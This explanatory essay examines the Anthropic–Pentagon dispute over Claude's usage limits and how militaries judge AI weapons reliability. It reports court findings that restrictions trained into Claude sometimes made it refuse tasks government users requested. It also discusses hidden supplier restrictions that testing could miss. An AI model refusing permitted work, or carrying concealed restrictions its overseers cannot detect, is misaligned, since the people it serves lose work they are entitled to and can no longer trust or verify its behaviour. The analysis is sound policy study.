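Rules like these depend on people who can carry out the tests and are free to report bad results. The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, as the Defense Department was trying to adopt AI faster, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The individual services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons they are testing.

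### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract negotiation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense became a dispute about who decides whether a model is fit for war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

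Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the company had never tested Claude for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Anthropic therefore objected that evidence was missing and gave no measured failure rate. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that dropping its limits on these uses would betray its founding purpose.

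The Department of War argued that commanders can't depend on a system if its supplier decides which lawful missions it may support. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. According to the department, Anthropic had also said that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a call during an attack.

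Both sides accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and they may have been closer on current practice than the lawsuits suggest. Fox News reported that the US military said people made the final decisions when it used AI tools during the conflict with Iran. The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could keep a limit on what the military did in future.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached opposite results.

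| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

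Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Once Claude is running on the defence department's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The judge also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

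The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the court held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it under the broader law, whatever the motive. The court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the other law, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress wanted protection from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

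Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

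### Could testing find a hidden restriction?

Anthropic said that by the time of the D.C. appeal, the department mainly feared that the company would secretly add limits before delivery and that tests might not catch them (Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*). Government lawyers told the California court that models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

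Testing can miss a supplier's restriction on a model if the restriction affects very few tasks. If it affects one realistic task in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one affected task. If it affects one in 100,000, that chance falls to 3%. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on missions the supplier is known to dislike, but they can't try every combination of weapon, place and order.

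This difficulty applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on distrust of the company. The government had some grounds for caution, since Anthropic had stated its limits and knew how to train restrictions into a model. But testers could also use those stated limits to decide what to look for.

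The argument is also awkward for the department, because if tests can't establish that a model will act when ordered, they are unlikely to establish that it will attack the right target. The model's opacity makes both hidden refusals and hidden mistakes hard to rule out, whichever company built it.

### Correct output and availability

Anthropic used "reliable" mainly to mean that Claude's output would be correct, while the department used it mainly to mean that Claude would be available when a commander needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

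A single success rate can hide the difference. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 orders to engage a target:

| | Right action | Wrong action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 949 | 50 | 1 |
| System B | 949 | 1 | 50 |

Models A and B both succeed 94.9% of the time, but A fails to act less often and B takes fewer wrong actions. A ship's captain facing incoming missiles in an empty sea might prefer A, because each failure to act could sink the ship. An officer choosing buildings to strike in a town should prefer B, because she can usually wait or use another method, while each wrong action may kill people who had nothing to do with the war.

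A good system should sometimes fail to act. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or request help when it can't stay within the commander's intentions. A supplier's restriction can look the same from outside, but the supplier chose its conditions and the commander may not know them. The department can reduce that problem by requiring suppliers to disclose every restriction and by counting refusals in realistic tests of the exact version it will use. It also needs a second system or a practised manual method, because jamming, a power cut or a contract dispute can make a model unavailable. The ban, for example, gave the department's own units 180 days to remove Claude.

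A contract that permits all lawful uses removes one obstacle to availability by settling what the department may ask the model to do. The model may still refuse a request, however, and the contract does nothing to ensure that it performs the task correctly.

### The cost of waiting for proof

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfectly aligned AI. Evidence from Ukraine gives this argument some support. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that Russian jamming cuts the link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. Software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that waited for the software to meet aviation's standards of proof would lose soldiers it could have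 saved by using the software sooner.

A simple calculation shows when acting without proof makes sense. Suppose a base expects ten missiles in a month, and each missile that gets through kills ten people. The base's crew would stop five missiles and an automatic system would stop eight, so the system would save 30 more lives. Suppose the system would also shoot down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights. With 40,000 flights that month and two people on each, it would kill four people, fewer than it saves, so the base should switch it on. But if the base expects only one missile, the system would save three more lives on average and still kill four people, so the crew should keep control.

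Using an imperfect weapon can be justified in some conditions, but the commander still needs estimates from tests of how often it fails. Urgency is a reason to do the most informative tests first. Urgency did not excuse leaving the Patriot's identification problem unrepaired, because exercises had already revealed it.

An unreliable weapon can also weaken the side that uses it. On 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt, but coalition pilots now had to worry about their own air defences as well as Iraq's. An enemy who finds a weakness in an AI weapon can also exploit it in every copy at once.

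Supporters of faster adoption can answer that a rival may accept these risks and win anyway. That is possible, especially where jamming prevents human control or attacks come too fast for people to respond. The argument is much stronger for missile defence, or for guiding a drone to a vehicle its pilot has already chosen, than for letting a model choose people to attack in a town. In Bondar's example, most of the advantage comes from automating the last part of the flight, and a person can still select the target before the link is lost.
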